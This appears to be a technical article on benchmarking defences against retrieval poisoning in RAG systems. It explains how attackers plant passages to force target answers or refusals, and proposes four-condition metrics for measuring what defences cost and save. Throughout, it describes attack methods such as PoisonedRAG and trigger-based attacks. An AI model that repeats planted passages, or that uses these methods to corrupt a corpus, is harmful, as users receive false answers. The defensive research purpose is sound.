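# Benchmarking defences against retrieval poisoning: measuring accuracy without attack, under attack and after defence

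## What retrieval poisoning is and what the defences do

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems answer questions by fetching passages from a document collection and giving them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Developers use RAG because a language model on its own has no information from after its training data ends and sometimes makes up facts. Google Search's AI Overviews, Microsoft's Bing and Perplexity all work roughly this way. Because the fetched passages become part of the model's input, anyone who can add text to the collection can influence the answers. Doing this deliberately is called retrieval poisoning. Researchers have published dozens of defences, but their results are hard to compare because a defence that keeps out the attacker's answer may also make previously correct answers wrong.

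### One question, from the corpus to the answer

Someone asks: "What is the name of the highest mountain?" The system has a corpus, the document collection it searches, which might be all of Wikipedia cut into short passages. A retriever turns the question into a vector (a long list of numbers) and compares it with a vector for every passage. For a question q and a passage t the score is

s(q, t) = sim(f(q), g(t)),

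where f and g are the encoders that produce the two vectors, sometimes one and the same, and sim is usually the dot product or the cosine. The k passages with the highest scores go forward. This k is the retrieval depth, and most experiments set it to five or ten. The system then joins an instruction, the k passages and the question into one prompt, and the answering model, the language model at the end of the chain, writes "Mount Everest".

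An attacker who wants the answer "Mount Fuji" plants text in the corpus, leaving the model and the question unchanged. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) explain that the attacker could maliciously edit a Wikipedia page, publish a fake news item or website that the corpus builder later collects, or be an insider with access to a company's files. The planted text, or poisoned passage, must score high enough to be among the top k passages retrieved, and must then lead the model to the attacker's answer.

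Each poisoned passage that is retrieved takes the place of a genuine one. With k = 5 and one poisoned passage, the model reads four genuine passages and one that names Mount Fuji. With five poisoned passages, it may read only passages that name Mount Fuji. Readers therefore need to know k to interpret the poison budget p, which is the number of poisoned passages per question.

### What attackers are after

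Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sort published attacks by aim. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a question and a wrong answer (the target answer) and tries to make the system give that answer. A denial-of-service attack is meant to cause a refusal, where the system replies "I don't know" to a question it could have answered. A trigger-based attack is also meant to cause a refusal, but only when the question contains a chosen phrase, such as a company's name. Seven of the thirteen attacks in their benchmark are targeted.

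The attacker's aim matters when comparing defences, because the same output can stop one attack and complete another. Several defences reply "I don't know" when the passages look suspicious, which is a partial win against an attacker who wanted the answer "Mount Fuji" but gives an attacker who wanted a refusal the intended result. Published evaluations mostly look at wrong answers. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 works and found that refusal attacks rarely get more than a single task inside a larger test suite.

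### The PoisonedRAG result

Most defence papers test against PoisonedRAG, an attack that appeared in 2024 and in the proceedings of the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three standard sets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. The first two are answered from Wikipedia and the third from web pages, and HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one article. The corpora held 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, in the same order. For each question, the researchers had GPT-4 propose a wrong answer and planted five passages supporting it. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly before the attack. Under attack, it gave the planted answer in 97%, 99% and 91% of its responses.

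This was a harsh setting because the system retrieved only five passages, as many as had been planted, so poisoned passages could fill the whole context. They made up 96% of the retrieved passages on Natural Questions and practically all of them on HotpotQA. It is more striking that five texts among millions reached the top than that the model then repeated them, since its context contained almost nothing else. When Zou and colleagues retrieved more passages than they had planted, the success rate fell.

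Later measurements vary widely. Zhang and colleagues, who scored answers with a language model instead of string matching, measured 62% for the same attack on Natural Questions, but only 11% after adding more passages with the correct answer to the corpus. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, cite newer attacks that need one passage per question, where PoisonedRAG used five. PoisonedRAG's own passages also often work singly. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found the target answer in 64 of 100 responses on Natural Questions when one of five passages was planted, and in 92 when all five were.

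### Where the defences act

Xu and colleagues counted 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences. Forty-two of the attacks begin by planting content in the corpus, but only four of the defences deal with the corpus itself, by checking where documents come from or by tracing a bad answer back to the text that caused it. Most other defences against poisoning assume the corpus is already poisoned and try to limit the damage between retrieval and the answer.

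The most direct way to do that is to remove suspect passages. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) observe in *TrustRAG* that passages written for the same question and the same false answer resemble one another. Their defence first splits the retrieved passages into two clusters and discards a cluster if its passages are unusually similar. A check on word overlap deliberately keeps a cluster that mixes one poisoned passage with genuine ones, so a single poisoned passage usually survives this stage. In the second stage, the answering model writes out what it can about the question without using the passages, compares this with the passages that remain, drops conflicting or irrelevant material, and answers from whichever source it judges more reliable.

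In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) present the AV Filter (for attention variance), which uses the model's attention weights. These numbers govern how strongly each word the model writes draws on each word of its input. A passage that attracts far more attention than the others is probably steering the answer, so the filter removes it. The method assumes that poison makes up less than half of the retrieved passages and that at least two genuine passages support the right answer, so it does not cover the setting of the original PoisonedRAG experiment. Other filters measure how predictable a passage's wording is or how closely the passage matches the question. One of these, by Cheng and colleagues, is called RAGuard, as are a layered defence by Pushkal Kumar and colleagues and a fact-checking dataset.

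Another family of defences keeps every passage but limits how much any one of them can affect the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which divides the passages into small groups and has the model answer from each group separately. In the keyword variant, which Dahal and Xiong adapt under the name KeywordAgg, the system extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps only the frequent ones. The model then writes the final answer from those keywords without seeing the passages again. One poisoned passage can corrupt only one group's answer, so "Fuji" is counted once while "Everest" is counted several times. Because this limits the attacker's influence, Xiang and colleagues can prove for some questions that no attack within stated limits will change the outcome. In their tests against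 PoisonedRAG and against planted instructions, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%. The defence may fail when an answer depends on two passages in different groups.

Some defences change only what the model is told to do with the passages. The simplest adds a sentence asking the model to be wary of unreliable evidence. Dahal and Xiong tested such a prompt as a control, and on HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, the system gave the attacker's target answer more often with the warning than without it. In *InstructRAG*, Wei, Chen and Meng (2024) have a model explain, for questions with known answers, which retrieved documents help and how they lead to the answer. They then use these explanations as examples in the prompt or as training data. They built the method to handle irrelevant text in ordinary search results, not deliberate deception.

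The same is largely true of the system in *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), usually written AstuteRAG. It asks the model to write passages from its own knowledge, groups them with the retrieved passages according to what they agree on, tracks the source of each, and picks the most reliable answer. There is some evidence that consulting the model's own knowledge is useful. In tests with real Google results and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model's own answer conflicted with the retrieved one on 19.2% of questions, and the model's own knowledge was right in 47.4% of those conflicts. However, a system that always sided with the model would be wrong in more than half of them.

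Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, change the model's computation. In an ordinary language model, the words of a later passage draw on the words of earlier ones, so a false passage may affect how the model processes a passage about Everest that follows it. Their method, SDAG, blocks attention between passages, while the question and the answer still draw on all of them. It requires no extra component or retraining, but it works only on models with open weights because it requires control over the model's internals. Without an attack, SDAG reduced accuracy, and a short round of fine-tuning was needed to restore it.

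The last family of defences consists of detectors that abstain. They compute a single suspicion score for the retrieved set, for instance from the gaps between the retrieval scores, and the system declines to answer if the score passes a threshold. Dahal and Xiong tested six such scores. Abstaining blocks correct answers as well as poisoned ones, so the user gets no answer whenever the detector wrongly flags a clean question.

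These families overlap. TrustRAG filters and then consults the model's own knowledge, and Dekel and colleagues report their best results against several poisoned passages when they combine SDAG with a filter. The version of a defence tested in a comparison may also differ from the published one. For example, Dahal and Xiong describe their versions of TrustRAG and KeywordAgg as adaptations, not exact reproductions.

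### Accuracy and attack success rate

Nearly all of these papers report two numbers. For n attacked questions,

accuracy under attack = (number of correct answers) / n

attack success rate (ASR) = (number of answers that give the attacker's desired output) / n.

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers when there is no attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the system to give the target answer. A fall in ASR need not bring an equal rise in accuracy, as three possible answers to the question about the mountain show.

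| Answer | Counts towards accuracy | Counts towards ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Everest | yes | no |
| Mount Fuji | no | yes |
| K2 | no | no |

If a system gave these answers in three runs, accuracy and ASR would both be one third. The remaining third is the answer that is wrong but not the attacker's, and "I don't know" would also fall into this group. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, accuracy on Natural Questions under the PoisonedRAG attack was 27% and ASR was 62%, so about one answer in nine was neither correct nor the attacker's. A defence can therefore lower the ASR by changing the attacker's "Mount Fuji" to another wrong answer, "K2", which leaves the user no better off.

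Accuracy and ASR can also add up to more than 100%. For an undefended system using the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 on HotpotQA, Zhou and colleagues report 27% accuracy and 81% ASR, so at least 8% of the answers counted as both correct and successful attacks. This can happen with string matching because an answer such as "Mount Everest, although one source says Mount Fuji" contains both names. Whether the second name should count depends on the scoring rule. Papers also define ASR differently. Zou and colleagues count only answers that contain the target, while Zhou and colleagues describe ASR as the fraction of incorrect answers produced when adversarial inputs mislead the system, which could include a wrong answer other than the target, such as "K2".

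### What a defence saves and what it costs

A system that refused every question would have an ASR of zero for targeted attacks. Zhou and colleagues rule out such a system by seeking the lowest ASR that keeps accuracy above a set minimum. Their results for Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, on HotpotQA with one poisoned passage per question from PoisonedRAG show how differently the defences behave (all figures in per cent).

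| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78 | 28 | 68 |
| RobustRAG, keyword variant | 54 | 51 | 27 |
| InstructRAG | 73 | 36 | 59 |
| AstuteRAG | 76 | 60 | 24 |
| TrustRAG | 78 | 74 | 13 |

On HotpotQA, RobustRAG raises accuracy under attack by 23 points but lowers it by 24 when there is no attack. The loss is consistent with the concern about processing passages in isolation, since HotpotQA questions require several passages. On RealtimeQA, Xiang and colleagues report no loss (71% with the defence, 69% without). InstructRAG reduces accuracy little without an attack, but it also provides little protection. TrustRAG appears to cause no loss, but its developers made these measurements themselves, on one dataset with one model. Its first stage alone reached only 38% under attack, so most of the protection against a single poisoned passage comes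 from the second stage, where the model uses its own knowledge. Mistral-Nemo could answer 57% of these questions without retrieval. For questions about a company's private documents, which the model knows nothing about, the second stage would have much less relevant knowledge to use.

Aggregate figures can hide what happened to individual questions. On 100 HotpotQA questions with one poisoned passage each, scored by string matching, Dahal and Xiong found that KeywordAgg removed the target answer from 15 responses and introduced it into 15 others, so the attack success rate (ASR) did not change. Detecting such changes requires running the same questions with clean and with poisoned retrieval, each with the defence off and on, and checking which answers the defence improves and which it makes worse.

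## The four conditions and what to compute from them

Papers on defences often report results for only three of the four conditions: the undefended system without an attack, the undefended system under attack, and the defended system under attack. They leave out the defended system without an attack. This omission is easy to miss because accuracy falls from the first condition to the second and partly recovers in the third, which makes the table look complete.

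| | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| Clean retrieval | A_c0 | A_c1 |
| Poisoned retrieval | A_p0 | A_p1 |

Each A is the share of questions answered correctly in that condition. Without an attack, the defence lowers accuracy by A_c0 − A_c1, and no other pair of conditions gives this number. This drop matters a great deal in practice because a system that is rarely attacked will nearly always run in the A_c1 condition.

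RAG Security Bench (RSB), by Zhang and colleagues, is a large example of the three-column design. It tests seven defences against thirteen attacks on fifteen datasets. Each dataset has a table of accuracy and ASR by attack and defence, and none of these tables has a row without an attack. A separate table gives accuracy without an attack, but only for the undefended system. RSB uses three sets of questions per dataset, one for each type of attack, so the published results need 107 runs per dataset (3 clean, 13 attacked without a defence and 91 attacked with one). Running the seven defences on clean retrieval for all three sets would have added only 21 runs per dataset.

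Some papers do report the fourth condition, in which the defence is on but there is no attack. Zhou and colleagues measure it for every defence they test, and their results show that RobustRAG lowers clean accuracy on HotpotQA by 24 points.

### Building a matched record

Dahal and Xiong save four answers to every question, one per condition, and hold everything else fixed. Their procedure comes down to four steps.

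1. Choose the questions and fix a target answer for each one before running any defence. Use the same target in all four conditions. In the clean ones it shows how often the system gives the target answer with no poison present.
2. Retrieve k passages for each question from the clean corpus. Add the poisoned passages and retrieve again with the same retriever and the same k. Save both sets, and keep the questions for which no poisoned passage reached the top k, since dropping them would make the attack look stronger than it was.
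3. Give each saved set to the answering model with the defence off and again with it on. Use the same model and the same decoding settings throughout.
4. Save every answer in full, then score all four with the same rule.

Decoding settings control how randomly the model chooses each word. If they allow randomness, some answers will change from run to run even without a defence, and an evaluator comparing undefended and defended runs will count such changes as effects of the defence. An evaluator who cannot switch the randomness off can run the undefended conditions twice and count how many answers change.

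Step 3 works as written only for defences that act after retrieval. A defence that rewords the question before the search will retrieve different passages, so it needs its own retrieval from both the clean and the poisoned corpus. The original question, the target and the two corpora stay the same as in the undefended runs.

Saving full answers let Dahal and Xiong correct one of their main results. An early version of their code kept only the first line of each final response from KeywordAgg, their adaptation of RobustRAG. The defence looked strong when scored on those first lines, because the target answer appeared in only 23 of 100 HotpotQA responses with one poisoned passage and in 26 with five. The raw logs still held the complete responses, which gave corrected counts of 60 and 91, so the defence did almost nothing by this measure.

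### Cost, damage, recovery and remaining loss

Four differences describe what happens to accuracy:

clean cost = A_c0 − A_c1

damage = A_c0 − A_p0

recovery = A_p1 − A_p0

remaining loss = A_c0 − A_p1

Damage describes the attack on the undefended system, and clean cost describes the defence in the absence of an attack. Recovery is what people usually mean when they say that a defence works. The remaining loss is the distance between the defended system under attack and the original system without one, and it breaks down in two ways:

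remaining loss = damage − recovery = clean cost + (A_c1 − A_p1).

The term in brackets is the accuracy that the defended system still loses to the attack. Zhou and colleagues report RobustRAG's accuracy on HotpotQA in all four conditions: 78% clean and undefended, 54% clean and defended, 28% attacked and undefended, and 51% attacked and defended. The damage is 50 points, the recovery 23 and the remaining loss 27, of which 24 points come from the defence lowering clean accuracy and only 3 from the attack. RobustRAG would therefore gain much more on these questions from a better way of combining evidence across passages than from stronger protection.

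The same calculation stops halfway for RSB. With the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, in which the attacker has no access to the retriever, Zhang and colleagues report these accuracies for TrustRAG on Natural Questions:

| Condition | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Clean, undefended (A_c0) | 82 |
| Clean, defended (A_c1) | not reported |
| Attacked, undefended (A_p0) | 27 |
| Attacked, defended (A_p1) | 68 |

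The damage is 55 points, the recovery 41 and the remaining loss 14. If A_c1 were 82%, the defence would not reduce accuracy on clean data, but the attack would still lower the defended system's accuracy by 14 points. If A_c1 were 68%, the attack would have no effect on the defended system, but the defence would lower accuracy by 14 points even without an attack. The published numbers fit both cases, and an operator would want to know which is true before installing TrustRAG.

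To assess how much accuracy is lost by using TrustRAG, Zhang and colleagues compare its accuracy under attack with that of the undefended system without an attack. They find that most of the drops exceed 20% and conclude that the protection substantially reduces accuracy. However, this comparison measures the remaining loss, which combines the accuracy lost to the defence with the accuracy still lost to the attack. They found better evidence of the defence's own effect in TrustRAG's logs, where the first filtering stage often removed every retrieved passage, even when all of them were genuine.

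Recovery can also be negative. RSB includes enlarged versions of its datasets, the largest with 30 added passages per question that support the correct answer. On the enlarged Natural Questions, the undefended system scored 98% without an attack and 89% under the PoisonedRAG attack, a damage of 9 points. With TrustRAG it scored 73% under the same attack, a recovery of −16 points. The ASR was 3% with and without the defence, so ASR alone would not show this drop in accuracy. The added passages probably explain much of the loss. Each begins with the question itself, so the genuine passages resemble one another much as poisoned ones do, and TrustRAG's first stage is designed to remove unusually similar passages. In a smaller expansion, with five added passages per question, TrustRAG discarded 94% of the genuine passages retrieved.

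This example is also a reason not to report recovery as a fraction of damage. For TrustRAG, the fraction is 41/55, or about 75%, on the original Natural Questions, but −16/9 on the enlarged version, which means very little. The ratio becomes unstable whenever the attack does little harm, so reporting the differences in points is safer.

### An attack that failed shows the cost

RSB has no clean run with a defence on, but for defences that act after retrieval, its Phantom results on Natural Questions and HotpotQA come close to one. Phantom, a trigger-based attack, failed completely on both datasets in RSB's default set-up. The F1-score for retrieving its poisoned passages was 0.00, so practically none of them reached the answering model. This failure depends on the set-up, since Phantom's ASR rose to 97% when Zhang and colleagues changed the similarity measure from cosine to dot product.

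| Defence | Natural Questions: accuracy | Natural Questions: ASR | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0 | 97 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | 69 | 30 | 84 | 15 |
| InstructRAG | 98 | 0 | 86 | 0 |
| RobustRAG | 84 | 14 | 85 | 13 |
| AstuteRAG | 95 | 0 | 93 | 0 |
| Perplexity filter | 96 | 4 | 98 | 2 |
| Norm filter | 96 | 3 | 96 | 3 |
| TrustRAG | 82 | 0 | 59 | 0 |

All figures are percentages. The perplexity filter removes passages whose wording is hard to predict, and the norm filter removes those whose vectors are unusually long. For this attack, the ASR counts refusals.

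On Natural Questions, RobustRAG lost 15 points of accuracy and TrustRAG lost 17, although there was almost nothing to defend against. Most of RobustRAG's loss came from refusing to answer 14% of the questions. TrustRAG refused none, so 18% of its answers were wrong with no warning to the user. On HotpotQA that share rose to 41%.

The HotpotQA figure for TrustRAG is hard to reconcile with the results of its developers, who found no loss on that dataset. They used Mistral-Nemo to answer the questions, while RSB used GPT-4o-mini. RSB's questions also each contain the trigger phrase, which may make the retrieved passages more alike than usual and so more likely to be removed by TrustRAG's filter. In the Phantom run on HotpotQA, the filter discarded 31% of the genuine passages. A difference of 38 points is still too large to ignore, and an ordinary clean run with TrustRAG switched on would have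 done much to resolve it.

Zhang and colleagues' choice of questions also inflates these losses somewhat. For the refusal attacks, they discarded every question to which the undefended system replied "I don't know" without an attack. The undefended system therefore starts with almost no refusals, so a defence can add refusals but can remove hardly any. TrustRAG and AstuteRAG, which draw on the model's own knowledge, might have answered some of the discarded questions, but the benchmark doesn't measure this.

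The paraphrasing defence has a language model reword the question before retrieval, in the hope that the poisoned passages will no longer match. On Natural Questions it lowered accuracy from 99% to 69% and raised the ASR from 0 to 30%. The reworded question may have retrieved less useful passages, leaving the model unable to answer, in which case the 30-point loss would affect every user. Or it may have retrieved poisoned passages that the original wording had missed, in which case the defence made a failed attack succeed. RSB gives retrieval scores only for the undefended system, so its tables don't show which happened. Running the paraphrased questions on the clean corpus would distinguish the two, because that corpus contains no poisoned passages.

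### Prevented and introduced failures

To count the failures that a defence prevents and introduces, Dahal and Xiong compare the answers question by question. They label an answer target-positive if the chosen scoring rule counts it as the target answer, and write r_c0, r_c1, r_p0 and r_p1 for the share of target-positive answers in the four conditions. Under poisoned retrieval, they define

P = share of questions whose answer is target-positive without the defence and not with it (prevented)

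J = share of questions whose answer is target-positive with the defence and not without it (introduced)

N = P − J = r_p0 − r_p1 (net reduction).

P and J are both shares of all attacked questions. Questions that are target-positive both with and without the defence count equally in r_p0 and r_p1, so they cancel in the difference, leaving only the questions whose result changed.

Their clearest example is TrustRAG on 100 HotpotQA questions, with one poisoned passage planted per question and string matching as the scoring rule:

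| | Target-positive with TrustRAG | Not target-positive with TrustRAG | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-positive without a defence | 40 | 20 (prevented) | 60 |
| Not target-positive without a defence | 20 (introduced) | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

TrustRAG prevented 20 of the 60 failures caused by the attack but introduced 20 new ones, so N is zero. It changed the result for 40 of the 100 questions, half of them for the worse. The totals don't show these changes, and counting only the successful attacks leaves out the failures that the defence introduced. The scoring rule accounts for some of these changes, since Dahal and Xiong manually confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the introductions.

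A defence can introduce failures only on questions where the undefended system did not already fail. With one poisoned passage there were 40 such questions, and TrustRAG introduced a target-positive answer on 20 of them. With five, the undefended system gave target-positive answers to 96 questions, leaving four. TrustRAG prevented 65 of those 96 failures and introduced one, lowering the total to 32. Four questions are too few to show whether the fall from 20 introduced failures to one reflects better behaviour by the defence. The five-passage result does show that TrustRAG's filter works far better when there are several poisoned passages, as expected from its design.

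To calculate P and J, an evaluator needs the answers to individual questions. A reader with only the published rates can still put a limit on J, because introduced failures cannot outnumber the target-positive answers of the defended system or the questions on which the undefended system did not fail:

J ≤ the smaller of r_p1 and 1 − r_p0.

For TrustRAG against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, RSB reports an ASR of 62% without the defence and 5% with it, so J can be at most 5% and P must lie between 57% and 62%. For RobustRAG, the ASR with the defence is 31%, so J could be anything from 0 to 31%. Introduced failures are therefore a greater concern for a defence that works moderately well than for one that removes nearly every target answer. If the attack never succeeds without a defence, r_p0 is zero and J equals r_p1. In the Phantom run, for example, all the refusals that paraphrasing added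 are introduced failures.

The matched record also shows how much of r_p0 the attack caused. Of the 60 target-positive answers on HotpotQA without a defence, 46 were new, meaning that the same question had not produced one with clean retrieval. The other 14 came from questions that were already target-positive without any poison, so the attack probably did not cause them, but anyone who skipped the clean undefended run would have attributed them to it. Dahal and Xiong then removed the poisoned passages from the retrieved set, left the others in their original order and put nothing in their place. The target answer disappeared in 45 of the 46 new cases. Since the removal did not bring back any genuine passage that the poison had pushed out, the poisoned text itself must have produced those answers, and not merely the lack of good evidence. On Natural Questions, 62 of 64 target-positive answers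 were new, and 60 of those depended on the poison.

### The clean-target change and the contrast

A defence can also make target answers more common when there is no attack. Dahal and Xiong measure this with the clean-target change,

H = r_c1 − r_c0.

On HotpotQA, adding TrustRAG raised the number of answers containing the wrong answer that the researchers had assigned to the question from 17 to 29 out of 100, so H is 12 points. No attacker had put anything in the corpus for these runs. TrustRAG tends to write long explanations, with a median of 170.5 words on a separate set of clean questions, and a long answer is more likely to include a given name or phrase.

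H differs from clean cost because an answer can be wrong without being the target answer. Dahal and Xiong also tried to measure the loss of correct answers, using a language model to judge answers to 200 clean questions per dataset. For TrustRAG, the judge's verdict was inconclusive on 147 of the 200 HotpotQA questions and 139 of the 200 from Natural Questions, so the loss remains unknown. KeywordAgg gave clearer results on Natural Questions. Of the 92 answers judged correct without the defence, 56 were still judged correct with it, 17 were lost and 19 were undecided.

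The four rates can also go into a single number, which Dahal and Xiong write as Γ and which appears here as G:

G = (r_p0 − r_c0) − (r_p1 − r_c1) = N + H.

The first bracket is the rise in target answers that poisoning causes in the undefended system, and the second is the rise it causes in the defended one. G is the difference between them, and it can be positive even when the defence gives no protection under attack. For TrustRAG on HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, the undefended rate rises from 17% to 60%, or 43 points, while the defended rate rises from 29% to 60%, or 31 points, so G is 12. TrustRAG did not lower the rate under attack. The rise was smaller only because the defended system already gave more target answers before poisoning, so all of G comes from H.

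This also happens with other defences. The counts below show results before and after switching each defence on, out of 100 questions with one poisoned passage each, scored by string matching.

| Dataset | Defence | Clean | Poisoned | N | H | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | KeywordAgg | 17 → 7 | 60 → 60 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| HotpotQA | Warning prompt | 17 → 4 | 60 → 72 | −12 | −13 | −25 |
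| HotpotQA | TrustRAG | 17 → 29 | 60 → 60 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Natural Questions | KeywordAgg | 2 → 3 | 64 → 42 | 22 | 1 | 23 |
| Natural Questions | Warning prompt | 2 → 1 | 64 → 70 | −6 | −1 | −7 |
| Natural Questions | TrustRAG | 2 → 11 | 64 → 46 | 18 | 9 | 27 |

On Natural Questions, KeywordAgg leaves fewer target answers than TrustRAG in both the clean and the poisoned condition, yet TrustRAG has the higher G. On HotpotQA, the two defences leave the same number under attack and KeywordAgg leaves far fewer without an attack, but its G is −10 and TrustRAG's is 12. Anyone ranking the defences by G would pick the worse one on both datasets, at least by this scoring rule. Dahal and Xiong recommend reporting N, H and G together with the absolute rate r_p1, but G adds little to the other three. With 100 questions, some of these differences are well within the range of chance, and only a significance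 test can settle whether they are real.

Comparing systems by how far their accuracy drops under attack can lead to the same mistake, because a system with low accuracy to begin with has less room to drop. In the HotpotQA results of Zhou and colleagues, the defended accuracy falls by 3 points for RobustRAG (from 54% to 51%) and by 4 for TrustRAG (from 78% to 74%). By this measure RobustRAG is slightly more robust, although TrustRAG's accuracy under attack is 23 points higher.

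### Rates over successful attacks only

Some evaluations run the defence only on questions where the attack has already worked. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, a paper from a different group than the one behind RSB, present an attack that spreads a false claim over two passages, and they measure how well it gets past defences with a bypass rate. To save computation, they apply each defence only to the attacks that succeeded without one, and report the share that still succeed. In the notation above,

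bypass rate = (r_p0 − P) / r_p0 = 1 − P / r_p0.

J does not appear in the formula. A defence could introduce a failure only on questions where the attack had failed, and the evaluation never runs the defence on those questions.

For example, in the paper's results, PoisonedRAG had an ASR of 32.3% on Natural Questions without a defence and a bypass rate of 51.6% against the AV Filter. The product of these rates is 16.7%, which is the ASR the paper reports with the filter on. This is also the result of assuming that the system is safe with the filter on every question where the attack failed without it. If the AV Filter caused the system to give the target answer on some of those questions, neither the bypass rate nor the 16.7% would include them. For several other entries in the same table, the defended ASR is not the product of the other two rates, so the defended rates may not all come from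 the same runs.

A bypass rate is the share of successful attacks that a defence fails to stop. It is a reasonable measure for an attacker but a poor way to judge the defence, because it can never exceed 100% and so cannot show that the defence has made matters worse. Dahal and Xiong tested a warning prompt that prevented 7 of the 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA but introduced 19 new failures. Its bypass rate would be 53 out of 60, or 88%, which suggests that the defence is weak but helps a little. However, the number of target-positive answers over all 100 questions rose from 60 to 72.

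## Choosing the questions, the corpus and the poisoned passages

The four conditions compare a defence with no defence on the same material, so the results depend heavily on that material. For example, adding correct passages to the corpus can protect an undefended system about as well as a strong defence would.

### Which questions to attack, and which to leave alone

Most evaluations use small question sets. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences, and eleven of them used 100 attacked questions per dataset. Several took their poisoned passages from the PoisonedRAG release, whose passages were written for a fixed set of questions. Similar results for a defence across these papers may therefore come from the same few hundred questions.

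RSB starts from a larger pool of 500 sampled questions per dataset. Zhang and colleagues discarded those on which the undefended system gave the attacker's desired output without an attack, and kept 100 for each type of attack. If the system answers "Mount Fuji" before anyone has planted a poisoned passage, the same answer later is not evidence that the attack worked.

However, the filter sets r_c0 to zero, which affects most of the other measures. The clean-target change H can no longer be negative, so it cannot show that a defence removes wrong answers the system was already giving. For instance, if Dahal and Xiong had filtered their questions this way, KeywordAgg's H on HotpotQA would have been zero or positive instead of −10.

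With one poisoned passage, Dahal and Xiong counted 60 target-positive answers on 100 HotpotQA questions, 46 of them new. Dropping the 17 questions that were already target-positive without the attack would also lower the ASR, from 60% to 55% (46 of 83). On Natural Questions, the same correction would lower it only from 64% to 63% (62 of 98), because the clean system gave the target answer only twice. The difference between the datasets may come partly from HotpotQA questions that ask the reader to choose between two named things. The wrong choice is then in the question, and string matching will find it in many correct answers.

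Clean accuracy rises after filtering because the discarded questions are ones the system got wrong. If a share A of the answers is correct, a share t gives the target, and no answer counts as both, then

accuracy after filtering = A / (1 − t).

Removing questions that the undefended system already answers with the attacker's target raises its clean accuracy. If the system answers 70% of questions correctly and gives the target for 10%, removing that 10% raises accuracy to 78%. The effect is greatest for yes/no questions, because the only wrong answer is the target. On BoolQ, a yes/no dataset, the undefended system in RSB therefore has a clean accuracy of 100%. This selection makes an attack look more damaging than it would on an ordinary sample of questions.

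The filter also makes the questions specific to one answering model. If RSB's 100 questions are reused with a different model, that model may give some of the target answers without an attack, in which case r_c0 will no longer be zero. Because RSB filters separately for each type of attack, a difference between its results for targeted and refusal attacks is partly due to the different questions.

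An evaluator with a matched record can report results both for all the questions and for the filtered subset without any further runs, because the clean undefended answers show which questions a filter would have dropped.

Filtering can even change the sign of the clean cost, so that a defence that raises accuracy appears to lower it. Suppose that, with no attack, the undefended system answers 350 of 500 questions correctly, gives the attacker's target answer on 50 and gives some other wrong answer on 100. A defence then loses 20 of the correct answers, but corrects 20 of the target answers and 10 of the other wrong ones. On all 500 questions, accuracy rises from 70% to 72%. On the 450 left after filtering out the 50 target answers, it falls from 78% to 76%.

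To measure how much accuracy a defence loses when there is no attack, evaluators should also include questions that the attack never targets. Targeted questions are an unusual sample even before filtering, because each needs a short, definite answer and a plausible wrong one. Users also ask questions that have several acceptable answers, need a long explanation or can't be answered from the corpus. A defence that extracts keywords or looks for agreement among passages may do worse on these. Untargeted questions are also easy to add because they need no target answer or poisoned passages, and an operator could draw a large set from the system's own logs.

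Questions that are not under attack are also worth running against the poisoned corpus. A passage planted for one question can appear in the results for another, and a filter may then discard genuine passages along with it. An evaluation limited to attacked questions would miss this.

An evaluator can run every question once without any passages, then report separate results for the questions the model can answer on its own and those it can't. For defences such as TrustRAG and AstuteRAG, a reader with a private corpus can then look at the results for the questions the model can't answer, which are more like the questions they would ask of that corpus.

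### How much correct evidence the corpus holds

A poisoned passage competes with the relevant passages already in the corpus, and standard datasets often contain few of these for each question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The team, which included several of the researchers behind RSB, retrieved five passages for each of 50 Natural Questions queries without an attack and had GPT-4o-mini judge which were relevant. Most queries had fewer than three relevant passages and only a few had four, so five poisoned passages would outnumber the relevant ones for nearly every query.

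RSB's enlarged datasets show what happens when the corpus holds more evidence. Zhang and colleagues measured these success rates for the black-box version of PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, with no defence:

| Correct passages added per question | ASR (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 30 | 3 |

The added passages work by taking places in the top five. To roughly estimate the effect, suppose an attacker plants five passages, the added passages match the question equally well, and the retriever picks five at random from the two groups. With 5 added passages, the top five would contain 2.5 poisoned passages on average, and poisoned passages would be the majority half the time. With 30 added, the average falls to 0.7 and the chance of a majority to about 1%, and no poisoned passage would be retrieved on 44% of the questions. The measured 11% is well below one half, so either the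 added passages ranked above the poisoned ones or the answering model tended to follow the added passages when the top five was split almost evenly.

These results show that redundancy in a corpus can protect an undefended system, but the amount of protection in RSB probably doesn't carry over to a real corpus. The added passages are synthetic, and each begins with the question, such as "What is the name of the highest mountain?", which makes them easier to retrieve than real articles about Everest.

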